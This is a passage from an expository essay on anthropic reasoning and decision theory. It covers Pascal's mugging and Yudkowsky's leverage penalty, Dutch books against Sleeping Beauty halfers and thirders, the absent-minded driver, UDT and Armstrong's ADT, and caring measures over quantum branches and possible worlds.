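Physicists have proposed dozens of alternatives. One measures time by how much space has expanded, which removes the huge advantage of young universes. But if we adjust that rule slightly in one direction, the youngness paradox comes back, and if we adjust it in the other direction, most observers are Boltzmann brains in cold, empty space. Another proposal counts only what happens in the finite region a single observer could interact with, but the result depends on the type of universe the observer starts in. A third compares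 processes starting when each settles into a steady pattern. It may avoid both Boltzmann brains and the youngness paradox, but it predicts the wrong strength for gravity. Few physicists think anyone has solved the problem.

Cut-offs also interfere with ordinary probability, as the physicists Alan Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin found. Suppose someone in each universe of the toy model tosses a fair coin, then sleeps for one hour on heads or two on tails. Before any cut-off, twice as many people will have woken up from short sleeps as from long ones. So when a sleeper wakes up, she should be 2/3 confident in heads. But she was only 1/2 confident when she fell asleep, and she has learned nothing new, because she knew that she would wake up either way.

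The numbers would make sense if some sleepers never woke up because time ended at the cut-off. Some physicists have taken this seriously and suggested a 50% chance that time will end in the next few billion years. Guth and Vanchurin disagree and suspect that the standard theory of probability may be wrong instead.

Choosing a cut-off because it gives acceptable results resembles choosing a reference class to avoid the doomsday argument, except that physicists can check a cut-off against observations. The cut-off based on the expansion of space agrees well with the measured strength of dark energy, and philosophers have no comparable evidence for their favourite reference class.

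### Pascal's mugging

Large finite numbers can cause problems too. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars. The stranger says that if you refuse, he will use powers from outside the simulation you live in to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 to the power of 3, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

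The stranger is almost certainly lying. But under Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis that takes L bits to describe starts with a probability of about 2^(-L), and a short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3. The hypothesis that he is telling the truth may be complicated, because it has to include his powers and the world they come from, but it isn't nearly complicated enough for its low probability to offset such a large number. Yudkowsky imagines a fraction written as a decimal point, as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by this fraction gives a number that is still, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

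The underlying problem doesn't need a mugger. Imagine one hypothesis of each length, where the k-bit hypothesis has a probability of 2^(-k) and puts 2^(2^k) lives at stake. To calculate the expected number of lives, we multiply each probability by its stakes and add up the results:

2 + 4 + 32 + 4,096 + 134,217,728 + ...

The terms grow without limit, so the sum doesn't converge. The sum for a prediction does converge, because no hypothesis can assign an observation a probability above 1. Its terms are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the total is at most 1.

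Not every large number has this effect. If the mugger threatened only 10^100 lives, a hypothesis more than 332 bits long would be improbable enough to offset the stakes. Yudkowsky regrets that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for almost any appeal to high stakes, because his problem depends on stakes that grow faster than their probability falls as hypotheses become more complex.

Paying might also *cause* 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths, but that possibility would offset the chance of preventing them only if the two were almost exactly equally likely. People do what they say they will at least slightly more often than chance, and any difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would outweigh everything else. You would probably refuse to pay, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow this calculation would have no reason to refuse.

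Another sensible reason to refuse is that paying would encourage more muggers, but that harm is tiny compared with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, so it can't justify refusing unless you have already found some way to discount the threat. A limit on how good or bad an outcome can be would solve the problem directly, but near the limit you would hardly care whether a disaster killed a million people or a trillion.

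### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the chance of having so much influence should be very small, because most people can't be in a position to decide what happens to most other people. Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty* and develops the idea in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013).

The argument is a matter of counting:

1. A person's fate might depend on up to ten major events, and up to ten people might share the responsibility for each. So at most 100 people can have this kind of control over any one person.
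2. In a population of N people, there are therefore at most 100 × N pairs of a decider and someone whose fate they decide.
3. Someone who decides the fate of X people uses up X of these pairs, so there can be at most 100 × N/X such deciders.
4. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them.

Because the chance falls in proportion to X, a mugger who claims to control twice as many lives is half as likely to be telling the truth. He therefore can't make his offer more attractive by naming a bigger number. This argument doesn't depend on the exact figure of 100.

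This argument wouldn't apply if someone produced an enormous amount of value without creating an enormous number of people. Yudkowsky also gives a version that counts physical events, or "causal nodes", instead of people. Very few events can each have a unique influence on 3↑↑↑3 others. This version covers more cases, but not those where a few events contain immense value.

The leverage penalty isn't enough. If the chance of saving X lives is 1/X, the offer saves one life on average, which is a good deal for five dollars. You might bargain the mugger down to X/500 lives for a penny. There are also infinitely many possible values of X, and each adds one expected life, so the sum still grows without bound.

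Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties. A hypothesis that takes L bits to describe and puts X lives at stake then contributes:

2^(-L) × (1/X) × X = 2^(-L)

These contributions add up to at most 1.

### Could humanity be this important?

If humanity survives and spreads through space, everyone who has lived so far will have had an extraordinary influence on the future. That may well be the case, but the penalty seems to rule it out.

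Yudkowsky calculates how unlikely this is. The galaxies we can reach contain about 10^80 atoms, and he uses the same number as a very rough estimate of how many centuries of life they could support. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, for at most about a century each. If each future life depends on up to ten major events, the chance of being one of the people who decide the future is around:

10^11 × 10 / 10^80 = 10^(-68)

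We need about 226 bits of evidence to overcome this, because 2^226 is roughly 10^68. That isn't much, since our eyes send the brain about a million bits per second. Looking around a room can show you that you are an early human. Only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries contain experiences like yours, so your experience favours being an early human by about 10^69 to 1.

Yudkowsky concludes that the penalty allows you to believe you have enormous influence, provided you think your experiences are at least as rare as that influence. They can be rare enough for influence over 10^80 lives, but not over 3↑↑↑3, because among that many people, far too many would be hallucinating the same evidence. The calculation also assumes that our surroundings are what they appear to be. If there are 10^20 simulations of early humans for every real one, your expected influence is much smaller.

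This leaves a gap, because the evidence only distinguishes you from later people. If humanity is about to die out, there won't be any later people, and your room looks the same. A rule that spreads weight evenly over every century of life favours this possibility by a factor of about 10^69, which is the doomsday argument again. The version that counts physical events mostly avoids this, since distant galaxies contain a similar number of events whether or not anyone lives there. But it would still favour theories in which the universe as a whole is smaller. Yudkowsky worried that his proposal might have crazy implications for anthropic problems.

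### The Muggle's mistake

Yudkowsky objects to the penalty mainly because it can make someone impossible to convince. He calls such a person a *Pascal's Muggle*, after the *Harry Potter* word for people without magic.

In his story, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10^100. You tell him that the chance of this is about one in a googolplex. He then tears open the sky, and through the gap you see him at a console with a button that will save them. You still refuse, because overcoming such a low probability would take more evidence than a brain can take in during a lifetime. It will always be more likely that your neurons are producing the whole scene by chance than that he is telling the truth.

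A few days later, a colleague shows you some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. You notice that, if they are correct, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. That would give people alive today too much influence, so you tell her the equations must be wrong. It is unreasonable to reject well-supported physics because of how many people might exist later.

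The penalty does allow for more sensible *behaviour*. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. Your probability that he will save X people rises from 1/X to a billion/X, so his offer is now worth a billion lives in expectation and you should pay. How much you would pay depends on the strength of his evidence, not on the number he names. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious, though, because you would hand over the money while almost certain that it will do no good.

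Yudkowsky thinks he would react differently: if something he had considered practically impossible happened, he would conclude that his original probability was wrong. This breaks the usual rules for updating, but he thinks it is reasonable for anyone who can't work out all the consequences of their beliefs in advance. The mugger can't get the same result by asking him to imagine the hole in the sky, because he would change his mind only if he actually saw it. This is probably how a sensible person would react, but Yudkowsky admits that he hasn't specified it precisely enough to program into an AI.

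### Belief, reality fluid or value

A reader of Yudkowsky's post thought this penalty could be about belief, reality fluid or values, and that reality fluid was more likely than belief. All three readings can lead to the same decision about paying the mugger, but they don't all imply that the colleague is wrong.

If the penalty is a rule of belief, you have to reject her equations. Yudkowsky asks what reality would have to be like for such beliefs to be accurate. His best guess is that every mathematical structure exists, and that each universe gets an amount of reality fluid that depends on the length of its program. Each event in a universe gets a share of its fluid. A universe with a googolplex of people would be real, but each person would have almost none of the fluid.

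He finds this somewhat plausible because the Born rule also seems to divide a fixed total among branches. But the idea doesn't help the colleague, because if reality fluid determines what you should expect to see, you should still be almost certain that you don't live in the universe her equations describe.

It is also unclear why reality fluid would be distributed this way. In the discussion of *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains*, a commenter points out that we favour short programs because our probabilities for infinitely many hypotheses must add up to 1. That is a reason to organise our beliefs this way, but it doesn't imply that universes with short programs are more real. The distribution of reality fluid would also have to depend on one particular machine for measuring program length, while our beliefs can leave the choice of machine vague.

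If the penalty is about values, you can accept the colleague's equations and care less about each person when there are more of them. You could still compare people within her universe as usual, because the penalty reduces everyone's importance by the same factor. The penalty matters only when you have to weigh that universe against a smaller one you might be living in. This would let physicists follow their evidence, but if you learned that the universe held twice as many people as you thought, you would have to care half as much about each of them, including your own children.

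## Choosing without asking which copy one is

A person's refusal to pay the mugger doesn't show whether she doubts his story or cares less about each victim when there are more of them. The same problem arises with bets offered to copies, where the numbers are small enough to check. Suppose the laboratory in the coin-and-copies case offers a ticket to every copy that wakes up. The ticket pays 1 if the coin landed tails and nothing if it landed heads. All the money goes into one account, and each copy wants the total to be as large as possible. What is the most that a copy should pay for a ticket?

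### Four prices for one ticket

On tails, two copies get the offer, so each has to decide whether to take the other's purchase into account.

Under *causal decision theory*, a copy considers only what its choice causes. It cannot affect the other room, so it treats the other copy's decision as fixed and counts only its own ticket. Under *evidential decision theory*, a copy considers everything its choice is evidence for. Both copies run the same program on the same inputs, so if one buys a ticket, the other almost certainly does too. An evidential copy therefore counts two tickets if the coin lands tails.

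If the price is x, a ticket gains 1 − x on tails and loses x on heads. SIA puts tails at 2/3, and SSA puts it at 1/2 if only the copies are in the reference class. This gives four possible prices:

| Decision theory | Credence | Expected gain from buying | Highest price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | SIA | 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x | 2/3 |
| Evidential | SSA | 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x | 2/3 |
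| Evidential | SIA | 2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x | 4/5 |
| Causal | SSA | 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x | 1/2 |

The person whose mind the laboratory recorded could also have chosen a maximum price before the toss, when she had no doubt about who she was. She would expect one purchase on heads and two on tails, so the expected value of buying at price x is 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x. She would therefore want her copies to pay up to 2/3.

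The other two prices do worse on average. At a price of 0.75, evidential copies that use SIA buy, and the account loses 0.125 per toss. At 0.6, causal copies that use SSA refuse tickets that would have earned 0.1 per toss. There are twice as many buyers on tails, and a good calculation should count this once. Causal copies that use SIA count it in their credence, while evidential copies that use SSA count it in the stakes. Evidential copies that use SIA count it in both places, and causal copies that use SSA don't count it at all.

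A copy that buys at any price below 2/3 could therefore be using causal decision theory with SIA or evidential decision theory with SSA. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) concludes that we can't infer either a copy's credence or its decision theory from its actions alone. Armstrong takes this to suggest that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. One could also conclude that the copy has a credence but its bets don't measure it. Rewarding accurate guesses instead of bets doesn't help, because we would still have to decide whether to score each copy or each toss.

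### Bets that guarantee a loss

Philosophers have looked for a stricter test than average profit. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Many philosophers think accepting one is a sign of irrationality.

In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock described a set of bets that guarantees a loss for Sleeping Beauty if she is a *halfer*, someone whose credence in heads stays at 1/2. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells her a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her another that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. Each bet seems to her to break even, so a tiny discount will persuade her to take it. On heads, she loses 15 on the first bet and wins 10 on the second. On tails, she wins 15 but loses 10 at each of her two awakenings, so she loses 5 overall in both cases.

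The trap works only if she is a causal decision theorist. An evidential halfer expects to lose 10 on each day if the coin landed tails, so she values the waking bet at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 and turns it down. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* accepts this arithmetic but argues that Beauty shouldn't be an evidential decision theorist. It argues that the −5 measures how welcome the news of her betting would be, whereas a rational person considers what her bet will cause. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position and concludes instead that causal decision theory is unsuitable for this problem.

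*Thirders*, whose credence in heads is 1/3, have the reverse problem. In 2010, R. A. Briggs showed how an evidential thirder can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. At each waking, she is offered a bet that loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. She counts this second bet twice on tails, so she values it at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, and a tiny discount is again enough to make her accept. She then loses 5 overall whether the coin lands heads or tails.

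Briggs also proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from Dutch books if Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Both accept a bet when this sum is positive:

sum over all worlds W of Cr(W) × N(W) × X(W)

Cr(W) is the credence in a world before anyone counts wakings, N(W) is the number of wakings in it, and X(W) is the gain from the bet at each waking. A causal thirder includes N(W) in her credence, while an evidential halfer includes it in her winnings. The proof compares Beauty with an imaginary person who wakes once in each world and bets at higher stakes. If that person's credences are consistent, nobody can guarantee her a loss, so nobody can guarantee Beauty a loss either.

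A Dutch book also has to be fair, in that the offers can't depend on information that Beauty lacks. In Hitchcock's example, a thirder buys a bet on Sunday that costs 15 and pays 30 on heads. On Monday only, the bookmaker offers her one that costs 20 and pays 30 on tails, so she seems certain to lose 5. But if she knows that he makes the second offer only on Mondays, she can infer from it that today is Monday. Her credence in tails then drops to 1/2, and she will refuse the bet. If he makes the offer on Tuesday as well, she comes out 5 ahead on tails. Hitchcock's solution was to have the bookmaker go to sleep, wake and forget on the same schedule as Beauty.

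Telling Beauty the day openly is fair, and it can expose some halfers to a sure loss whichever decision theory they use. David Lewis thought that Beauty should be 2/3 confident in heads once she learns that it's Monday. At that point she would pay 20 for a bet that returns 30 on heads. If she had also paid 15 on Sunday for a bet that returns 30 on tails, she would lose 5 however the coin landed. Kai Draper and Joel Pust, who devised a set of bets of this kind, found that it fails against *double halfers*, whose credence in heads stays at 1/2 even after they learn the day.

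### White, black and grey rooms

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a case in which Beauty's wakings are alike but not identical. She wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and can see the colour of her room. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

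Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three of the four results of the coins are still possible, and in each of them she wakes in a white room exactly once. Halfers and thirders should therefore agree that each has probability 1/3. In two of the three, the second coin came up "opposite".

A bookmaker offers her two bets:

- Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin comes up grey.
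- Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin came up "opposite".

If she accepts every offer, she always loses 2. She pays 44 and gets back 42 on grey, and pays 68 and gets back 66 on "opposite".

She should accept the first bet under either decision theory, because it returns 21 on average. A causal decision theorist refuses the second bet because it costs 24 and returns only 2/3 × 33 = 22 on average. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she will also accept in a black one, because the rooms differ only in colour. If the outcome is "opposite", she would then gain 9 twice, so the bet is worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She therefore accepts both bets, which guarantees the bookmaker a profit.

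Her mistake is to consider an unrepresentative selection of black rooms. Betting in a black room loses money only if the other room is grey, and she has ruled that out by waking in a white room. Conitzer adds that a causal thirder would say that evidential halfers make two errors. They count the effects of a choice once for every similar situation, and they fail to give a world more credence for containing several identical ones. The errors cancel when all the similar situations are identical. White and black rooms are similar but not identical, so only the first error remains.

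An evidential decision theorist could escape by denying that her choice in a white room is any evidence of her choice in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we should expect her to be kind to people on her right. We could also stipulate that a brain scan has shown Beauty that colour doesn't affect her decisions.

The trap doesn't need amnesia either. Two people who think alike and share an account can fall into it at the same time, one in a white room and the other in a black room. Conitzer is more cautious about calling them irrational, because rational people with conflicting goals can end up worse off together. These two, however, want exactly the same thing.

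Causal thirders do well in a wider range of cases. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that they match the best prior policy in any game where the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each decision. This protects them from Dutch books if they know in advance what bets to expect, their bets don't affect each other or any later waking, and they always get the same offer in situations they can't tell apart.

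### The absent-minded driver

These conditions fail when one choice determines whether there will be another. In a problem by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, a driver's route home has two identical intersections. Leaving the road at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second 4, and continuing past both 1. When he reaches an intersection, he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*. *Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, defines it as forgetting information that one previously had.

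Suppose first that the driver can't choose at random. Before setting off, he should plan to continue, because if he plans to leave, he will do so at the first intersection and get 0. But when he reaches an intersection, he may think it is equally likely to be either one. Leaving then seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, so he wants to leave instead. As Battigalli (1997) explains, Piccione and Rubinstein's point is that the driver may abandon the best plan even though his preferences never change.

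He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, the trip is worth:

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p = 2/3, at 4/3. But reconsidering can still cause trouble. With this policy he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so when he finds himself at one, he should be 3/5 confident that it is the first. If he now chooses a new p for this intersection and any later one, he expects:

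3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This is 1.6 at p = 2/3 and 1.8 at p = 1/3, so he seems to have a reason to switch to 1/3. But a driver who uses 1/3 from the start averages only 1.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that he controls only the intersection he is at. At the other one, he should assume that he follows the original policy. Let q be his chance of continuing here. If this is the first intersection, continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, because he will use the original policy at the second. His expected payoff is therefore:

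3/5 × 2q + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 8/5

The result is 8/5 whatever q is, so he has no reason to change his plan.

This is causal reasoning with SIA's way of counting. A causal driver who used SSA would be 2/3 confident that he was at the first intersection, and would want to continue every time. The reply shows that the best policy is stable, but worse policies can be stable too. Suppose two copies each press a button. They get a payoff of 1 if both press left, 2 if both press right, and nothing if they press different buttons. A causal copy that expects the other to press left will press left too, and neither has a reason to change. An evidential copy assumes they will press the same button, so it chooses right.

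In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues treat two approaches as alternatives to finding the best policy in advance: evidential reasoning with a generalised form of double halving, and a generalised form of thirding. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2024 that evidential reasoning with generalised double halving can match that policy. Anthony DiGiovanni's LessWrong post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* identifies two conditions the proof needs. The agents who act exactly as you do must be the same ones who share your exact evidence, and you must care about their payoffs as much as your own. The white and black rooms violate the first condition.

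*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether changing the rules for self-locating credence could make causal decision theory endorse the policy that is best ex ante. This is useful for understanding how agents behave, but adjusting credences to get the right actions gives us little reason to think the credences are accurate.

### Choosing a policy with UDT

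We can also calculate the best prior policy and follow it, as in UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In the form that people now usually discuss, it works as follows:

1. List the ways the world might be and give each its prior probability.
2. List the possible policies. A policy specifies what to do for every set of memories and observations the program might have.
3. For each policy, work out what would happen in each world if every copy of the program followed it.
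4. Multiply the value of each result by the prior probability of its world, and choose the policy with the highest total.
5. Look up what the policy says to do in the present situation.

In the ticket case, buying at price x is worth 1 − 3x/2, so the copies buy at any price up to 2/3. For the driver, the best policy is p = 2/3. In Conitzer's example, buying the first bet is worth 1 on average and buying the second whenever it comes up is worth −3, so the program buys only the first. The program can choose without knowing which copy it is or which intersection it is at, because the same policy applies to all of them.

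The drawback is that an agent who follows UDT sometimes gives up money for the sake of an outcome she knows didn't happen. Suppose a man who reliably predicts people's choices tosses a fair coin, tells you it landed tails and asks for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have paid you $10,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an agent who follows UDT pays. Someone who has already seen tails may reasonably object that she gets nothing for her $100. UDT also requires a prior that is still worth following after you have learned more.

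### Linked copies and what they value

Armstrong presents ADT as a version of UDT for anthropic problems. It uses only what both sides of the credence dispute already accept, which is the ordinary probability of the coin, what each agent values, and the fact that identical copies decide alike. An agent follows three steps:

1. Look for a *linking*, meaning a restriction on which combinations of choices the agents could make, such as "we will choose the same."
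2. Check that it is *self-confirming*. If every agent believes it, their choices must make it true.
3. Assume that the linking holds, and choose the action with the highest expected value under the ordinary probabilities.

The linking "we will make opposite choices" fails the second step for identical copies. If both believed it, they would reason the same way and make the same choice.

Agents can use ADT even if they aren't identical. Suppose each copy has an independent 50% chance of liking the ticket's colour enough to value it at an extra 0.05, and otherwise cares only about a common cause. The copies can assume they will choose alike at prices below 2/3 or above about 0.717. Between those prices, that assumption could lead one copy to buy and the other to refuse, which would make the assumption false. Armstrong leaves open how different agents should divide the gains from cooperating,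 and doesn't claim that ADT is the ideal decision theory.

The most the copies will pay now depends on how they value each other's gains. If they add up everyone's gains, buying is worth 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x, so they pay up to 2/3. If they care about the average gain, two winners on tails count the same as one, so buying is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x and they pay up to 1/2.

If they also include the technician in the average, the price rises to 4/7, and with enough bystanders it approaches 2/3, just as the probability of tails did under SSA. Armstrong therefore compares choosing a reference class to choosing whose welfare to average. That makes the choice easier to understand, although a decision theory can't determine which choice is right.

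Selfish copies are harder to deal with. Suppose the laboratory creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White on heads, with equal probability, and both on tails. They are alike except for their names, and each keeps her own winnings. Beauty could be selfish in two ways:

- If she cares only about her own body, a world with only Snow White is worth nothing to her. Buying is worth 1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − x), so she pays up to 2/3.
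- If she identifies with whoever has her psychology on heads, she counts Snow White's loss there as her own. Buying is then worth 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x), so she pays up to 1/2.

Two equally selfish people can disagree about the price because they disagree about who would have been "me" if only one copy existed. Armstrong suspects that selfishness isn't a stable idea, and that agents who could redefine it would want to.

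A forum comment on *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers* proposes settling such bets with reality fluid. The comment assumes that a person's fluid never increases, and that it divides and recombines through repeated wakings and amnesia. In Beauty's case, half goes to heads and a quarter to each waking on tails. If the two quarters recombine in one woman who keeps all the money, she should pay up to 2/3. But if copies with a quarter each never merge and each keeps her own winnings, weighting their gains by their fluid gives 1/2. The price therefore depends on who gets the money as well as on how the fluid divides.

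### The Presumptuous Philosopher as a gambler

Armstrong applies ADT to the philosopher who bets on the larger universe. Suppose there is one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion in the larger one, and the two universes are equally likely based on physics alone.

If the philosopher wants to maximise everyone's total winnings, he should bet on the larger universe at odds of up to a trillion to one, because a trillion philosophers win if he is right and only one loses if he is wrong. He can do this while believing that both universes are equally likely. Armstrong thinks this makes the bet no stranger than any other decision that weighs enormous gains against tiny probabilities, though Pascal's mugging shows that such decisions can themselves be strange.

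Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher will bet only at even odds because, although he knows the others will bet too, their winnings are no use to him. This seems to assume that the philosopher is selfish in the psychological sense. If he cares only about his own body, Armstrong's treatment of Beauty and Snow White implies that he should accept the long odds as well.

The paradox doesn't arise if each possible universe contains exactly one philosopher. SIA makes the larger universe a trillion times more likely, but an observer there is a trillion times less likely to be the philosopher, so the two effects cancel.

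ADT similarly treats the doomsday argument as a fact about preferences. Suppose survival and an unrelated event each have a probability of 1/2, and survival would make the total human population a thousand times larger. Someone who values average welfare would value a ticket that pays on the unrelated event about 500 times as highly as one that pays the same prize on survival, although she thinks both events are equally likely. The unrelated event can happen without survival, so the prize might be shared among far fewer people. Under ADT, physicists and forecasters still rely on ordinary evidence to judge which universe we live in and how likely extinction is.

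### The case for updating anyway

Combining SIA with evidential decision theory led to the largest overpayment for the ticket and let Briggs's bookmaker guarantee a profit. DiGiovanni nevertheless defends combining evidential decision theory with SIA, or with SSA if the reference class is broad.

He first denies that Beauty has to suffer the sure loss. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together lose money and commit to taking only the first. If she can't, she has to decide on the second bet by itself when she wakes. That bet looks good to her because she thinks tails is likely and that her choice settles what happens on both days. She can no longer change the first bet, so the combined loss from the two bets doesn't show that taking the second was a mistake.

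One could object that she doesn't believe in her rule for updating if she would bind herself to ignore it. DiGiovanni replies that she uses the rule whenever she has a decision to make, and that a binding commitment leaves her no decision to make. He has no argument against people who treat following the best prior policy as a basic principle, but he doesn't share their intuition. He sees no reason, after the toss, to give weight to the world where the coin landed the other way, because that world doesn't exist.

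The overpayment is harder to excuse, because it can also happen with ordinary evidence. In DiGiovanni's example, taken from Paul Christiano, a calculator that is right 99% of the time shows that a mathematical statement is true. You initially thought the statement was 50% likely, so you should now give it odds of 99 to 1. But suppose many copies of you have such calculators and you care about all their winnings equally. 99% of them see "true" if the statement is true, but only 1% do if it is false. An evidential decision theorist who has already updated will count this difference again and bet at 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1. Christiano thinks this is clearly a bad bet. DiGiovanni accepts that the betting odds differ from the credence, and sees nothing wrong with considering both how likely a world is and how many people your choice affects there.

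He also argues that refusing to update can lose people money, and shows this by adding a bet to Carlsmith's jacket case. In that case, one of ten people, chosen at random, gets a red jacket on heads, and all ten get one on tails. Each person in red can take a bet that gains $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, this is worth 1/2 × 1/10 × $5 − 1/2 × $1 = −$0.25 to each person. Someone who doesn't update on her red jacket still gives heads a probability of 1/2. If she also thinks the others might decide differently, or doesn't care about their money, she will value the bet at up to $2 and take it. People who don't update can avoid this loss only if they count the other nine people's losses.

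DiGiovanni's most general argument is that beliefs about the world shouldn't depend on decision theory or altruism. If we chose credences to produce the right bets, an evidential decision theorist would have to change her estimate of the coin when she became selfish, and someone unsure about decision theory would have to adjust their estimate to reflect that uncertainty. This is a good reason not to treat the price of a ticket as a measure of belief, but it doesn't show that SIA is correct. DiGiovanni supports SIA with a separate argument about how likely a person was to exist, which he finds plausible rather than conclusive.

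In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that people who expect their later selves to update in ways they don't want have a reason to make themselves updateless now. Most future agents may descend from people who did this, so it would be odd if updating were correct and almost nobody updated. DiGiovanni wasn't troubled, because those agents would have had predecessors who bound them, and he has no such predecessor.

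Dai then asked which prior an updateless person should keep. Someone might resolve today to follow today's prior once he has solved the philosophical problems. After solving them, he could reason that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about updatelessness, and so return to the prior he had then. Another reader asked whether anyone would want to give their ten-year-old self that kind of power.

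## Weights as degrees of caring

Armstrong's copies pay different prices for the same ticket depending on whose winnings they value, and they don't need to know how real anyone is to set those prices. Some people conclude that there is no fact about how real anyone is. They take the weights in anthropic problems to express how much an agent cares about each copy, branch or world, and a weight interpreted this way is a *caring measure*.

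### Caring about every future self

Greaves (2003) worked this view out for quantum branches in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. Her example is Alice, who believes the many-worlds interpretation and is about to measure a particle's spin. Saunders had argued that Alice should feel uncertain about what she will see. On his argument, she shouldn't expect oblivion, because surviving twice isn't death, and she can't expect to see both results at once, because neither of her successors will. The only remaining option is to expect one result without knowing which.

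Greaves replies that Alice has nothing to be uncertain about. One later person sees up, another sees down, and each is connected to Alice the way anyone is connected to the person they will be tomorrow. Alice should therefore be certain that she will see up and certain that she will see down, though she will never see both together. The question of which successor will really be her has no answer, just as there is no answer to where exactly an electron is when it has no exact position.

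The squared amplitudes still matter, because Alice has to trade her successors' interests against each other. Suppose she can sign a form. If she signs, someone will force-feed olives, which she hates, to the successor who sees up, and give chocolate to the one who sees down. If she doesn't sign, nobody eats anything. Let the olives be as bad as the chocolate is good, and let up and down have squared amplitudes of 2/3 and 1/3. Signing is then worth:

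2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

She shouldn't sign. An ordinary gambler would do the same calculation but say that olives were more likely, whereas Alice says she cares twice as much about the successor who gets them.

Her reason for caring about both comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is that later people have the right psychological and causal connections to you. If he is right, caring about your own future has only ever meant caring about people connected to you in this way, and when there are two of them, you have two people to care about. Wallace, who has defended Saunders's view, calls this alternative in some ways more radical.

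It is harder to say why Alice should care in the ratio 2 to 1. The Deutsch-Wallace derivation assumes that she is indifferent to how someone carries out a measurement, but different methods produce different patterns of branching, and Greaves doesn't see why Alice must ignore this if she isn't uncertain. Greaves rejects caring equally about every branch, because the number of branches isn't well defined. She suggests that we may have to accept, more or less without proof, that rational people care in proportion to squared amplitude. She denies that a successor with a small weight is less real, and says instead that there is *less of* that successor. This sounds a lot like reality fluid, though Greaves allows readers who dislike such talk to do without it.

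### From branches to possible worlds

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai leaned towards a caring measure over all possible worlds because he saw no way to avoid an arbitrary prior. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but every prior seems to contain information, such as the choice of machine behind a universal distribution. Saying that evolution built a useful prior into our genes doesn't solve the problem, because if evolution learned from the world, it must have started from a prior of its own. Treating the weights as values avoids this but, as Dai says, it adds another hard problem to those we already have about values, and that problem may never be solved.

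In 2014, a LessWrong post presented a more radical version as an imaginary conversation. A tells B about creatures who evolved in a simulation of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. The creatures have built a civilisation, and one of them has worked out how to destroy it. B hopes they survive. A then says that the outcome will be kept secret, and later that the simulation has stopped. B still hopes as much as before, because the hope is about what the rule would lead to, whether or not anyone runs it. B's hope weakens only when A says that the rule takes millions of bits to describe.

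B thinks that "existence" has no meaning across all possible worlds, and just cares more about the simple ones. This leads to the same choices as believing that simple worlds are more likely to exist. When A suggests that we would be extremely unlikely to find ourselves in a simple world, B asks what weights A is using to call it unlikely.

Another discussion on the forum was about programs that would compute a conscious person but nobody ever runs. One commenter said they would be mildly surprised, though pleased, to discover any metaphysically significant reality fluid, because people in a universe without it would have the same evidence for it that we do. This is a good reason to distrust our sense of being especially real. A program's reasoning about its own existence follows the same steps with or without reality fluid, so its conclusion isn't evidence either way.

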